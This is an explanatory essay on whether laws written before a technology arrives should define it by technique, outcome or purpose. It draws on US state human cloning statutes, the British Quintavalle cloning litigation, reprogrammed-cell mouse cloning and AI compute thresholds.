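# Defining a prohibited technology by technique or by outcome in laws written before it is deployed

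## What a legal definition must do before a technology exists

An anticipatory law restricts a technology before anyone uses it, or before its main methods have settled. Its drafters therefore have to define something that does not yet exist or is still changing. For example, a legislature that wants to prevent the birth of cloned babies can ban a laboratory procedure or ban the creation of a certain kind of child, and the two bans will not cover the same cases.

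The United States faced the choice between defining a prohibited technology by technique or by outcome in 1997, a few months after Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep. In *Message to the Congress Transmitting Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*, President Clinton (1997) proposed a bill to prohibit any attempt to create a human being by somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT), the method used to create Dolly. The bill would not have covered a scientist who produced the same child by another method.

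In somatic cell nuclear transfer (SCNT), a technician removes an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of the egg's DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a donor's body cell. An electrical or chemical stimulus then starts the egg dividing, much as fertilisation would. The embryo carries the donor's nuclear genes, plus a little DNA from the egg. The procedure is the same whether a doctor then places the embryo in a womb or a researcher keeps it in a dish for some days and takes stem cells from it.

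Whether it made sense to name the procedure depends on why one objects to cloning. Clinton was following the advice of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1997), whose members agreed in *Recommendations of the Commission* that nuclear transfer was not yet safe to try on humans. Naming SCNT suits that objection, and the commission wanted a sunset clause so that Congress would reconsider the ban in three to five years. But the commission also recorded fears that a cloned child would have a weaker sense of individuality, and that cloning would tempt some people to treat others as objects. Those fears apply however the child is made, so a ban drafted to address them would have to describe the child.

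### Technique, outcome and purpose

A law's trigger is the fact that brings a thing under that law. In a technique definition, the trigger is how someone made the thing, such as by nuclear transfer or by inserting a foreign gene. In an outcome definition, the trigger is what the finished thing is or can do. Examples are a child with the same genes as another person, a plant that survives a weedkiller, and an AI model that can break into a bank's computers. In a purpose definition, the trigger is what people design or hold the thing for, so the same embryo may be lawful in a research laboratory but unlawful in a clinic that intends to implant it. Writers on crop law call technique definitions process-based and outcome definitions product-based.

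A statute can define what it prohibits by both technique and intended outcome. Clinton's bill applied only when someone used nuclear transfer in an attempt to create a human being, so it did not prohibit cloning cells, DNA or animals.

Crop breeders change a plant's DNA in two main ways. In mutagenesis, they alter the plant's own DNA without adding foreign genes. The older method is to expose seeds to radiation or chemicals, which damage the DNA at random places. Breeders then grow thousands of plants and keep the few with a useful trait. The newer method, gene editing, uses an enzyme to cut the DNA at a chosen place, and the cell leaves a small change when it repairs the cut. In transgenesis, breeders insert genetic material from a species the crop cannot be crossed with, such as a bacterial gene that makes maize poisonous to certain insects. A small mutation can look the same whether it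 came from radiation, editing or chance, so an inspector who has only the seed may be unable to tell which method the breeder used.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes an AI model as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a particular arrangement. During training, the developer exposes the model to data, and a program repeatedly adjusts the parameters. For a language model, the data is mostly text, and each adjustment makes the model a little better at predicting what comes next. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, usually floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. After the main training run, called pre-training, developers usually refine the model with smaller amounts of further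 training.

A law that applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute works like a technique definition, because it depends on how the developer made the model. Nobody can determine the amount of compute by observing what the model does, and two models with the same abilities may fall on opposite sides of the threshold. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops corresponding to the level of danger it once marked. Compute is a proxy, something easy to measure that a law uses in place of the harm. Heim and Koessler, who favour such thresholds, call it an imperfect one.

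### Cases caught and cases missed

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not involve the harm the law targets and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. A single sentence of a statute can have both faults. For example, a legislature might want to prevent the birth of any child who is a genetic copy of someone already born. One draft forbids putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus is gone. Another forbids bringing about the birth of a child with the same nuclear genes as another person.

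| What someone does | Is this the harm in view? | Ban on the procedure | Ban on the kind of child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performs nuclear transfer and implants the embryo; a child is born | Yes | Covers it | Covers it |
| Performs nuclear transfer to obtain stem cells, with no pregnancy | No | Covers it (over-inclusive) | Leaves it alone |
| Turns a skin cell into an embryo by a new method that needs no egg; a child is born | Yes | Misses it (under-inclusive) | Covers it |
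| Splits an ordinary IVF embryo; identical twins are born | No | Leaves it alone | Covers it (over-inclusive) |
| Performs nuclear transfer after altering one of the donor's genes; a child is born | Yes | Covers it | Misses it (under-inclusive) |

An outcome definition fits the harm only as well as its wording describes that harm, as the last two rows show. The phrase "the same genes" poorly describes what this legislature objected to.

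Schauer (1991) argues in *Rules and the Rule of Law* that this sort of misfit is part of having rules at all. A rule is a generalisation that stands in for the reason behind it. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Officials could treat the age as a rule of thumb and make exceptions whenever it gives the wrong result. If they follow it even in those cases, the generalisation has become what Schauer calls entrenched, and he counts only entrenched generalisations as rules. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book on the subject, notes that Schauer does not consider a rule defective merely because it covers too much or too little.

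Schauer also notices that a rule that covers too much is easier to repair than one that covers too little. Suppose a restaurant has a sign that reads "No dogs allowed". A waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule to suit its purpose, and few people would complain. A waiter who relies on the same sign to turn away a bear adds a prohibition that the sign does not contain. Schauer warns that this contrast can mislead, since much depends on whether one reads a lawmaker's silence as a deliberate omission. Still, judges who meet an unforeseen method are in the second waiter's position, as British judges were when they had to decide whether an embryo statute covered nuclear transfer.

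### When someone pays for precision

A legislature could avoid this trouble over wording by enacting something looser, such as a duty not to create children by means that offend human dignity. Legal theorists call such a duty a standard, whereas a rule is a command whose content lawmakers fix in advance. In Schauer's example, a police officer enforcing a limit of fifty-five miles an hour only has to establish how fast the car was going, but one told to "ensure safe driving" has to decide for herself each time what that means.

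*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by their costs. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more later, because people deciding how to act and those who judge their acts afterwards must work out what the standard requires. If people can find out at low cost how a rule applies to an act they are considering, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is settled only after they act.

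Rules and standards are both harder to use in laws written before a technology exists. Drafters who choose a rule must make it precise when they know least about the technology, and they may have to revise it when the technology changes. Drafters who choose a standard leave a court to decide what it means, usually after someone has built the technology. That is soon enough for many harms, but not when the law is meant to prevent a certain kind of child from ever being born or a certain kind of organism from ever being released.

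The choice between rules and standards is separate from the choice between technique and outcome as the trigger, but people debating new technologies tend to confuse the two. A law can name a technique vaguely, as a statute covering "modern biotechnology" does, or an outcome exactly, as a requirement that cars stop within a stated number of metres does.

### How new methods unsettle old words

A legal definition written before a technology exists relies on assumptions about the future that may prove wrong. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) classifies the problems that can result. New technology may require special laws, or it may make an existing law uncertain in its application, over- or under-inclusive, or obsolete. Her examples range from railways to the internet, and the most relevant here is the word "mother". Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who bore a child was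 also its genetic parent, so, adoption aside, drafters had no reason to specify which of the two the word meant. Afterwards they could be different women, and a rule that gave custody to "the mother" became ambiguous even though its wording had not changed.

She illustrates over- and under-inclusion with a stock example from legal philosophy, a ban on vehicles in a park, and applies it to imaginary vehicles. The ban would needlessly cover silent, clean "bubble cars" that bounce harmlessly off whatever they hit. Noisy "hover cars" might escape it by flying above the park instead of driving through. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is a real example of obsolescence. Congress passed it to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tapes. People then began copying over the internet, and the act has done little for copyright owners since.

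Better drafting can prevent some of this. Bennett Moses separates two problems that legal philosophers have called "open texture". The first, which she takes from H. L. A. Hart, is vagueness at the edges of a word, such as whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle. A careful drafter can settle that in a definitions clause. The second, from Frederick Waismann, is that a case nobody imagined may always arise, which no definitions clause can deal with.

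The usual remedy is technology-neutral drafting, which means describing results instead of devices. Her example is a law that requires every car to have ABS brakes. A fairer version would require every car to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, so that any braking system could qualify. That version would still exclude a car with weak brakes that kept people safe in another way, such as by detecting hazards earlier. Drafters could keep broadening the goal until the law read "All must act so as to preserve human life", which would give a car manufacturer no practical guidance. She advises drafting in terms of the highest goal at which the law still works in practice. That advice is sound, but drafters cannot easily know which goal that is for a technology they have not seen.

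Some very general outcome definitions work. Killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, as Bennett Moses observed in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes much further and argues that the general tools of the common law, many of them centuries old, govern new technology better than special statutes, which it describes as "bespoke but brittle rules". Many technique definitions are indeed brittle. But the murder example works because everyone can recognise a death, and because the law of murder does not have to specify in advance which devices are too dangerous to build, whereas an anticipatory law usually has to specify something similar.

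Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 works and concluded that a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have made its assumptions false and its effects less likely to be mostly good. This can happen because people stop obeying the rule, because obeying it no longer produces the intended effect, because its purpose has lapsed, or because it has begun to do harm. For definitions by technique, the main risk is that obeying the rule no longer produces the intended effect. For example, a laboratory could obey a ban on nuclear transfer and still clone a child by another method.

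### Schuett's test for a definition of scope

The fullest checklist for AI law comes from Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), later revised to cover the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. It sets six requirements. A definition should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive. It should be precise, so that one can tell clearly whether a case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. It should be practicable, meaning that someone can apply it with little effort, using information that is usually available. It should also be flexible enough to survive technical progress. Schuett derives the first four requirements from European and American legal principles such as proportionality and legal certainty, but treats practicability and flexibility only as good legislative practice.

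By this test, he finds that the term "artificial intelligence" should not set the scope of a law, because it is vague and covers game-playing programs as well as systems that can ruin lives. He proposes that lawmakers instead name the sources of risk, which he sorts by how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. These categories correspond closely to technique, purpose and outcome. He judges all three kinds of definition to be precise, understandable and practicable but under-inclusive, and finds that only definitions by use avoid over-inclusion. He considers definitions by capability flexible, calls the flexibility of definitions by use debatable, and marks that of definitions by technique "unknown" because nobody can say whether today's methods will last. He prefers to combine elements, as in a law on police use of facial recognition that relies on one named type of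 machine learning.

Schuett concedes that the scoring is subjective, and he seems generous in rating capabilities as practicable. His examples are simple, such as whether a system can physically act on its surroundings, but the capabilities that worry legislators most are harder to establish. Heim and Koessler think capability tests indicate risk better than compute does, but are much harder to carry out and come too late to serve as a first filter. Schuett doubts that anyone can define human-level general intelligence precisely enough for a statute. He suggests instead naming capabilities that might lead to it, such as an agent's ability to improve its own performance step by step. Read literally, that definition would also cover a chess program that learns by playing against itself.

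### Notice, harm and the cost of a mistake

The main argument for defining a technology by technique is that people can apply the definition in advance. A biologist knows beforehand whether she is about to perform nuclear transfer, and a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. This matters most where the penalty is criminal. Schuett cites a 1926 US Supreme Court decision, which held that a statute denies due process if people of ordinary intelligence must guess at its meaning. The advantage shrinks once a product leaves the laboratory, as with an edited seed whose origin inspectors cannot trace, and enforcement then depends on records.

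Outcome definitions target the harm rather than the method, so nobody gains by switching methods, and a legislature need not amend them each time a new method appears. But they are hard to apply in advance, because nobody can show that an embryo would become a healthy child without trying to bring one to birth, or test what a model does until some version of it exists. Purpose definitions spare legitimate work, but they depend on evidence of intent, and someone can still implant an embryo made for research.

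Evasion weakens some technique definitions more than others. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts training compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a less capable, and therefore less risky, model. A ban on listed cloning methods has no such safeguard, because an unlisted method could still produce a cloned child.

The consequences of a poor definition also depend on what the law does to the things it covers. Many human cloning statutes are outright bans. British law allows much embryo research only under licence, European law allows genetically modified crops only with authorisation, and some AI laws merely require developers to notify a regulator and run tests. An over-inclusive definition ends harmless work under a ban, whereas under a licensing scheme it adds an application, a fee and perhaps some years of delay, which can still be enough to stop a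 small laboratory or seed company. Heim and Koessler rely on this difference when they recommend compute thresholds as a first filter, with closer tests of the model to decide which precautions its developer must take. Such a filter can be over-inclusive, but it cannot correct for a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because the regulator may never hear of it.

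## Cloning statutes that name nuclear transfer

Congress has never banned human cloning, so the American bans are state laws. *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015), an appendix to a report by The New Atlantis, a journal that opposes cloning, lists seventeen states that prohibit cloning to produce a child. Seven of them also prohibit making cloned embryos for research, and the other ten allow it. Nine of the seventeen define cloning wholly or partly as nuclear transfer, but they attach different conditions to the term, so the laws differ in what they cover.

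### Four ways to write the ban

California's 1997 ban, the first by a state, defined cloning as transferring the nucleus of a human cell "from whatever source" into a human egg without a nucleus, to start a pregnancy that could lead to a birth. Arkansas's 2003 definition, which LegalFix's *§ 20-16-1001. Definitions* reproduces, names both a method and a result. The method is putting genetic material from one or more body cells into an egg after removing or inactivating the egg's own nuclear material. The result is a living organism, at any stage of development, that is "genetically virtually identical" to a human organism that exists or once existed.

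Iowa's current law, section 707C.3 of the state code (Iowa Legislature, *Definitions*, 2007), defines human reproductive cloning as "human asexual reproduction, using somatic cell nuclear transfer", for implantation in a woman's uterus or a substitute for one. The definition expressly excludes nuclear transfer done to create embryonic stem cells. Performing or attempting reproductive cloning is a felony.

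Arizona's 2010 statute, *Production of human embryo or human-animal hybrid*, makes it a misdemeanour to create a human embryo outside the body "by any means other than fertilization" of a human egg by human sperm. The statute still defines the offence by technique, but it names the one permitted method and prohibits all others, including any not yet invented.

| Law | Method | Result | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
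| California, 1997 | Nucleus of any human cell into a human egg without a nucleus | A human being, created or attempted | To start a pregnancy that could lead to a birth |
| Arkansas, 2003 | Genetic material of a body cell into an egg without a working nucleus | A living organism "virtually identical" to another | None in the definition |
| Iowa, 2007 | Nuclear transfer from a body cell into a human egg | None beyond "reproduction" | Implantation |
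| Arizona, 2010 | Anything except joining egg and sperm | A human embryo outside the body | None |

An Arkansas prosecutor would have to prove both that the defendant used nuclear transfer and that the resulting organism was genetically virtually identical to an existing or previously existing human. The ban is therefore narrower than one that named only the method. For example, it might not cover a scientist who heavily altered the donor's genes before the transfer.

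California did the opposite in 2002, when its first ban was about to expire. Under the text now in force, as given in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 24185*, no person shall "clone a human being or engage in human reproductive cloning". To clone still means to use nuclear transfer, now into a human or an animal egg. Reproductive cloning means creating, by any method, a human fetus that is "substantially genetically identical to a previously born human being". Because "or" joins the two terms, the outcome definition adds to the technique definition instead of limiting it.

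A definition that names a procedure can still be imprecise in its other terms. The egg's mitochondrial genes can make a clone slightly different from the nucleus donor, as the National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) notes. Arkansas's definition allows for this with the word "virtually". Montana's law refers to a child who is "genetically identical" to someone else, so a defendant there could argue that most clones do not qualify. Iowa defines an egg as a human ovum, which excludes transfer into a cow's egg. The New Atlantis lists Virginia among the states that clearly prohibit cloning for research, but the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006) reported that this was uncertain because the law does not define "human being".

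Henry Greely, a Stanford law professor who had studied the bills that followed Dolly, described many worse examples to a Senate committee in *Testimony of Prof. Henry T. Greely* (2002). A Florida bill would have banned making a "second genetic duplicate" of a person, which presumably left making a first one legal. Other bills defined cloning as the "replication" of a person by growing a cell through each stage from egg to newborn, which seemed to him to describe ordinary reproduction. New Jersey enacted that wording two years later.

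Greely considered California's definition the best, but he thought it might cover some fertility treatments in which a doctor moves a nucleus into an egg and then fertilises the egg with sperm. The resulting child would not be a copy of anyone. Arizona's later law avoids this problem because such an embryo comes from an egg and a sperm.

### Methods that the definitions do not name

At least three other methods could produce a genetic copy of a person or something resembling a human embryo. The table shows how the four laws, California's 2002 outcome clause and two laws with different wording apply to these methods. In 2008, Illinois prohibited transferring to a uterus "anything other than the product of fertilization" to start a pregnancy. In 2013, Rhode Island prohibited nuclear transfer to start a pregnancy and the division of embryos to make identical human beings.

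| Law | Splitting an embryo | Embryo from reprogrammed cells | Embryo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1997 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Arkansas, 2003 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Iowa, 2007 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Arizona, 2010 | Unclear | Probably covered | Covered only if it is a human organism |
| California, 2002 clause | Covers only a twin created after the other's birth | Covered if it becomes a fetus and the donor had been born | Covered only if it becomes such a fetus |
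| Illinois, 2008 | Not covered | Probably covered on transfer to a uterus | Covered on transfer to a uterus |
| Rhode Island, 2013 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Embryo splitting starts with ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A technician separates the cells of a two- to eight-cell embryo, or cuts a slightly older embryo in half, and each part may grow into an identical twin. The nuclear-transfer definitions do not apply because nobody puts a nucleus into an emptied egg. In Arizona, a defendant could argue that fertilisation produced both embryos, and a prosecutor could reply that the second did not exist until someone divided the first. Rhode Island's clause settled the question there, but the law was due to expire in 2017.

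A clinic could split an embryo, implant one half, and freeze the other to implant years after the first twin's birth. According to Quintero's *Cloning Californians* (2002), the committee that advised California before the 2002 law worried about this "delayed twin" but concluded that the issue was not before it. The definition it proposed, which the legislature largely adopted, might still cover some delayed twins, depending on whether a clinic "creates" the fetus when it splits the embryo or when it implants the frozen half.

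Reprogrammed cells create a larger gap in these statutes because they can produce a cloned animal without nuclear transfer. Scientists make these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells or iPS cells, by returning ordinary body cells to an embryo-like state, usually by adding four genes. The process needs no egg. iPS cells can form all the tissues of the body but do not normally form a placenta, so producing an animal from them takes a further step called tetraploid complementation. Researchers fuse cells of early mouse embryos to make a host embryo with twice the normal number of chromosomes, inject ten to fifteen iPS cells into it, and transfer it to a surrogate mother. The host cells mainly form the placenta and other supporting tissue, and the iPS cells form the body. Apart from the added genes, the pup is a genetic copy of the animal that supplied the original body cells.

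Three laboratories produced live mice in this way in 2009. Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *iPS cells produce viable mice through tetraploid complementation*, obtained 27 live pups from three of the six lines of reprogrammed cells they tested. The best line gave 22 pups from 624 embryos (3.5%), about the same rate as the laboratory achieved with ordinary embryonic stem cells. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *iPS Cells Can Support Full-Term Development of Tetraploid Blastocyst-Complemented Embryos*, obtained four pups from 387 embryos (about 1%), one of which grew to adulthood. The third laboratory described its results in *Adult mice generated from induced pluripotent stem cells* (2009).

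Success rates soon rose, but they varied by cell line. In 2011, *Generation of Healthy Mice from Gene-Corrected Disease-Specific Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells* reported 43 live pups from 151 embryos with one cell line, or 28.5%, and 20 of them reached adulthood. Another line gave 39 pups from 644 embryos, but only one lived for three weeks. By comparison, Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts at nuclear transfer.

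The success of these mouse experiments does not establish that the method would work in people. The early donor cells came from mouse embryos instead of adults, although *Pluripotency of induced pluripotent stem cells*, a review from one of the three laboratories, reports that later work was not limited to fetal cells. According to Scientific American's *Meet "Tiny," a mouse grown from induced stem cells*, Qi Zhou, the lead scientist on the largest of the 2009 experiments, said the experiment was not meant as a first step towards creating a human being.

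If someone made a child by this method, Iowa's ban would not apply. Arkansas's ban would not apply either, because the child would meet the definition's requirement of genetic identity but not its requirement about an egg. Arizona's ban probably would apply, though a defence lawyer could point out that the host embryo came from an egg and a sperm. California's outcome clause would cover a copy of any person who had been born, but not a copy of a donor who was never born, like the mouse embryos that supplied the cells in 2009. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, Bernard Lo and colleagues reviewed the cloning laws and concluded that narrow ones could not keep up with cellular reprogramming. They recommended banning the implantation of a near-identical genetic copy of a person, however the copy was made.

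Embryo models are structures that scientists grow from stem cells to resemble an early embryo. They involve neither fertilisation nor nuclear transfer, so whether Arizona's ban covers them depends on its definition of "human embryo". Freedom of Research's *United States* (2019) gives that definition as "a living organism of the species homo sapiens" during its first fifty-six days of development. The definition includes no test, such as whether it could develop to birth, for telling an organism from a cluster of cells that only looks like one. A scientist in Arizona therefore cannot be sure whether making a very complete model is a crime. Illinois avoids the problem because its ban concerns what a doctor puts in a uterus. It allows a model in a dish but prohibits using one to try to start a pregnancy, whether or not the model counts as an embryo.

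### Why drafters chose narrow wording

Drafters had good reasons to name a procedure. In laboratories, "cloning" also means copying genes, cells and plants, and a loosely worded ban might have stopped such work. Gene cloning had already led to new treatments for diabetes and haemophilia. Arkansas therefore exempted research that uses nuclear transfer to make DNA, tissues, organs or animals (Justia 2003). It also exempted IVF and other fertility treatment, unless the doctor specifically intends a child who is "genetically identical" to someone else. Because this exemption omits the word "virtually", a fertility doctor accused of cloning could claim it by arguing that the egg donor's mitochondrial genes make the child slightly different from the person cloned.

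Stem-cell research was more contentious. Scientists hoped to use nuclear transfer to obtain stem cells that a patient's immune system would accept. The Iowa Legislature's *Human Cloning* (2002) banned this along with cloning for birth. Its *Human Stem Cell Research and Cloning* (2007) allowed it and lists access to stem-cell therapies and cures among the law's aims. Both laws defined cloning by nuclear transfer. The legislature only had to add a purpose to the definition to change which uses were lawful.

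In January 1998 a Chicago scientist, Richard Seed, announced that he intended to clone a human being. *Cloning Policy in the United States* (The New Atlantis, 2015) describes two rival Senate bills that soon followed. Senator Ben Nighthorse Campbell's bill would have prohibited cloning for research, therapy or pregnancy, with a civil penalty of up to $5,000. It would also have prohibited research aimed at "otherwise creating a human embryo", which could have restricted IVF research. Senator Dianne Feinstein's bill would have prohibited only implanting the product of nuclear transfer in a woman's uterus, with a fine of $1 million. It protected research and would have expired after ten years. Medical organisations, the biotechnology industry and many scientists opposed the cloning bills of that year, and neither Senate bill came to a vote.

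In July 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 for a bill from Representative Dave Weldon to prohibit the creation of cloned embryos. The House passed it again in 2003, but the Senate did not vote on it either time. In 2007 the House voted 213 to 204 against a bill from Representative Diana DeGette that resembled Feinstein's. Representative Brian Kerns had proposed a compromise in 2001 that would have banned cloning procedures carried out with the intent to implant the result, but Congress did not enact that either.

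Supporters of the Weldon approach held that cloning is complete once the embryo exists. First Things' *Arizona Public Policy Communicates Message that Human Cloning is Immoral* defends this view, under which implantation is only one possible use of a clone. Supporters also objected that a ban on implantation alone would allow researchers only to freeze a cloned embryo indefinitely or destroy it. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender said that such a law would "create a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law".

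Greely replied that nearly all the arguments against research cloning were really arguments against any research that destroys embryos, which federal law did not prohibit when it was privately funded. Some people also feared that cloned embryos would be taken from laboratories to clinics. He called that argument "largely silly", because someone willing to break the law would probably find it easy to make the embryo and hard to bring it to birth. His reply is persuasive about the risk of cloned babies, but it does not address the objection to destroying any embryo. Better drafting could not have resolved that dispute. American bills almost always defined cloning by a specific procedure, and the two sides disagreed about which step to prohibit.

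### Bans that nobody has tested

For years the state bans covered a technique that did not work well in humans. In 2001 the company Advanced Cell Technology made human embryos by nuclear transfer, but they stopped dividing at four to six cells. A South Korean team led by Hwang Woo Suk announced in 2004 and 2005 that it had made stem cells from cloned human embryos, but investigators found that it had fabricated the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon first produced such cells in 2013. Oregon had no cloning law, but the same experiment would have been illegal in the seven states that banned cloning for research. California allowed such research, but its publicly funded laboratories could not use the new cells because Mitalipov had paid the women who provided eggs.

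By then, scientists had less need for nuclear transfer. Reprogramming also yields stem cells that match a patient, without eggs or cloned embryos, and Zhao and colleagues already described it as a preferred alternative in 2009. Iowa's exemption for stem-cell research therefore protects a technique that fewer scientists now need, and its ban does not cover reproductive use of reprogramming, which has largely replaced that technique.

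Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone. Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raelian religious movement, announced one in December 2002, but more than three years later it had still not released the genetic tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fertility specialist Panos Zavos said in January 2004 that he had implanted a cloned embryo in a woman. Two weeks later, he said the pregnancy had failed.

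The absence of clones is poor evidence that the bans work. More than half the states had no cloning law in 2015, and nobody has confirmed a cloned birth in those states either. Greely expected professional condemnation, the risk of lawsuits and the Food and Drug Administration's disputed claim of authority to deter "all but the most reckless physicians" even without a statute. The high rate of miscarriage and birth defects in cloned animals is another deterrent. Without a cloned child, courts have not had to decide how close "virtually identical" has to be.

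Some faults are still visible without a test case. Iowa's definition, for example, does not cover embryo splitting or reprogrammed cells. Over-inclusion can also become apparent before a ban is tested, because researchers who obey the ban have to give up lawful aims from the day it takes effect. Iowa's legislature made room for stem-cell research within five years, before anyone had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. People harmed by an under-inclusive ban are unlikely to complain so early, and a legislature might not act on the gap until someone had used an unlisted method to produce a child.

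## The British courts and a cloning method the 1990 Act did not foresee

Between 2001 and 2003, British courts had to decide whether an embryo law covered a cloning method that its drafters had not foreseen. Parliament passed the law, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, more than six years before scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The Act makes it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the regulator it set up. Its reach therefore depends on what counts as an embryo. Section 1(1) defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". It also included an egg in the process of fertilisation, and treated fertilisation as complete once the egg had become two cells.

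Section 3(3) listed activities that no licence could authorise and that carried up to ten years in prison. Paragraph (d) prohibited "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from a cell of a person or another embryo. Parliament had reason to think that these clauses dealt with cloning. The Act grew out of the Warnock report of 1984, which described a possible method in which a scientist would replace the nucleus of a fertilised egg with one from an adult. Anyone who did that would be working on an embryo as the Act defined it and would therefore need a licence, which paragraph (d) ruled out.

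Dolly's makers started with an unfertilised egg. If a scientist used their method on human cells, the Act, read literally, would not cover it. Paragraph (d) would not apply because no embryo exists when the scientist removes the egg's nucleus. An embryo develops later, but without sperm, so it is never one "where fertilisation is complete".

Even the words "a nucleus taken from a cell" describe the method inaccurately. Pattinson and Kind point out in *Using a Moot to Develop Students’ Understanding of Human Cloning* that Dolly's makers fused the whole body cell with the emptied egg, as cloning laboratories still do, without first extracting the cell's nucleus. British judges and many textbooks described this step wrongly. The error made no difference to the British case, but a defendant charged under a statute that prohibits transferring a "nucleus" could try to argue that fusing a whole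 cell is not covered.

### Nine weeks without regulation

The government believed for years that the Act covered cloning by nuclear transfer. A minister told the House of Lords that government lawyers had confirmed this in 1997 (Hansard, 2001). In 1998 the HFEA announced that the method needed a licence and said it would not issue one for treatment. In January 2001 new regulations allowed embryo research aimed at developing therapies. They did not mention nuclear transfer, because ministers thought the Act already covered it.

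The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed both cloning and destructive research on embryos, asked the High Court to declare that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. According to Pattinson and Kind, the Alliance hoped that a gap in the law would force Parliament to act, and that Parliament would then prohibit all cloning.

On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane agreed with the Alliance that the Act applied only where there was fertilisation, which nuclear transfer does not involve. The ruling made cloning lawful and unregulated, both for research and for birth. According to spiked's *Phoney debate about cloning* (2001), people began to worry that Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who wanted to clone a child, would come to Britain to do it.

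The government introduced a bill a week later, and it became law on 4 December, nineteen days after the ruling. The one operative rule of the UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". Like Arizona's later statute, it named only the permitted method, so it would also have covered an embryo made from reprogrammed cells. But because the Act applied only to implantation, a British laboratory could make cloned embryos for research without anyone's permission until the government won its appeal in January. The Alliance had obtained a ban on implanting cloned embryos, which almost everyone already opposed, but not on creating them for research, which divided Parliament.

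### How the higher courts read the definition

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling on 18 January 2002 by reading extra words into the definition of an embryo. *Purposive Interpretation and the Regulation of Technology* (Adcock and Beyleveld, 2007) gives the new reading, in which an embryo is a live human embryo where, "if it is produced by fertilisation", fertilisation is complete. Lord Phillips said that Parliament would certainly have included cloning in the Act if it had known of the technique in 1990, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Cloned embryos are covered by UK law*. The court ordered the Alliance to pay costs of about £100,000 and refused it permission to appeal.

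The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled on the case on 13 March 2003. All five judges accepted that nuclear transfer is not fertilisation but still found that the Act covered cloned embryos. Lord Bingham, with whom two of the others agreed, held that the words "where fertilisation is complete" only fixed the moment from which the Act treats an embryo as one, and were not part of what makes something an embryo. Lord Millett thought section 1(1) merely limited the Act to embryos that are live and human. Lord Steyn was prepared to accept the Court of Appeal's extra words, but preferred to treat the phrase about fertilisation as an example of what Parliament wanted to regulate.

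Under this approach, called purposive interpretation, courts read a provision in light of what Parliament was trying to achieve. Lord Steyn added, in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, that judges should generally treat an Act as "always speaking", meaning they apply its words to the world as it is now. That principle alone does not determine how far the words can stretch, so the Lords turned to an abortion case, *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v Department of Health* (1981), for a test.

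The Abortion Act 1967 protected abortions only if a doctor terminated the pregnancy. In 1967 that normally meant surgery. Hospitals later began to induce labour with drugs, and nurses carried out much of the procedure over many hours on a doctor's instructions. Judges held by three to two that this was lawful. Lord Wilberforce dissented, but later courts adopted his account of how to interpret a statute when facts change, and Lord Bingham treated it as authoritative.

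Lord Wilberforce presumed that Parliament legislates for the state of affairs it knows about. A court may apply an Act to new facts if they belong to the same "genus", or general kind, as the facts Parliament had in view, or if the Act has a clear purpose that cannot be fulfilled otherwise. Judges should be less willing to extend an Act when its wording is strict or when Parliament meant it to apply narrowly, and much less willing when the new subject differs "in kind or dimension" from the old one. They may never fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done if it had known.

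Lord Bingham thought that cloned embryos passed easily. They and IVF embryos are very similar organisms, and the main difference, that a cloned embryo could grow into a copy of somebody, was a reason to regulate it. He found it harder to say whether the Act was permissive or restrictive, since it allowed some research but limited a freedom scientists had previously had. But he thought Parliament had plainly not meant to leave any live human embryo in a laboratory outside the licensing system. He gave the example that a court cannot apply an Act about dogs to cats, but can apply it to animals that people did not regard as dogs when Parliament passed it and do now. In terms of Schauer's restaurant sign, Lord Bingham treated the cloned embryo as a new breed of dog, whereas Mr Justice Crane had treated it as a bear.

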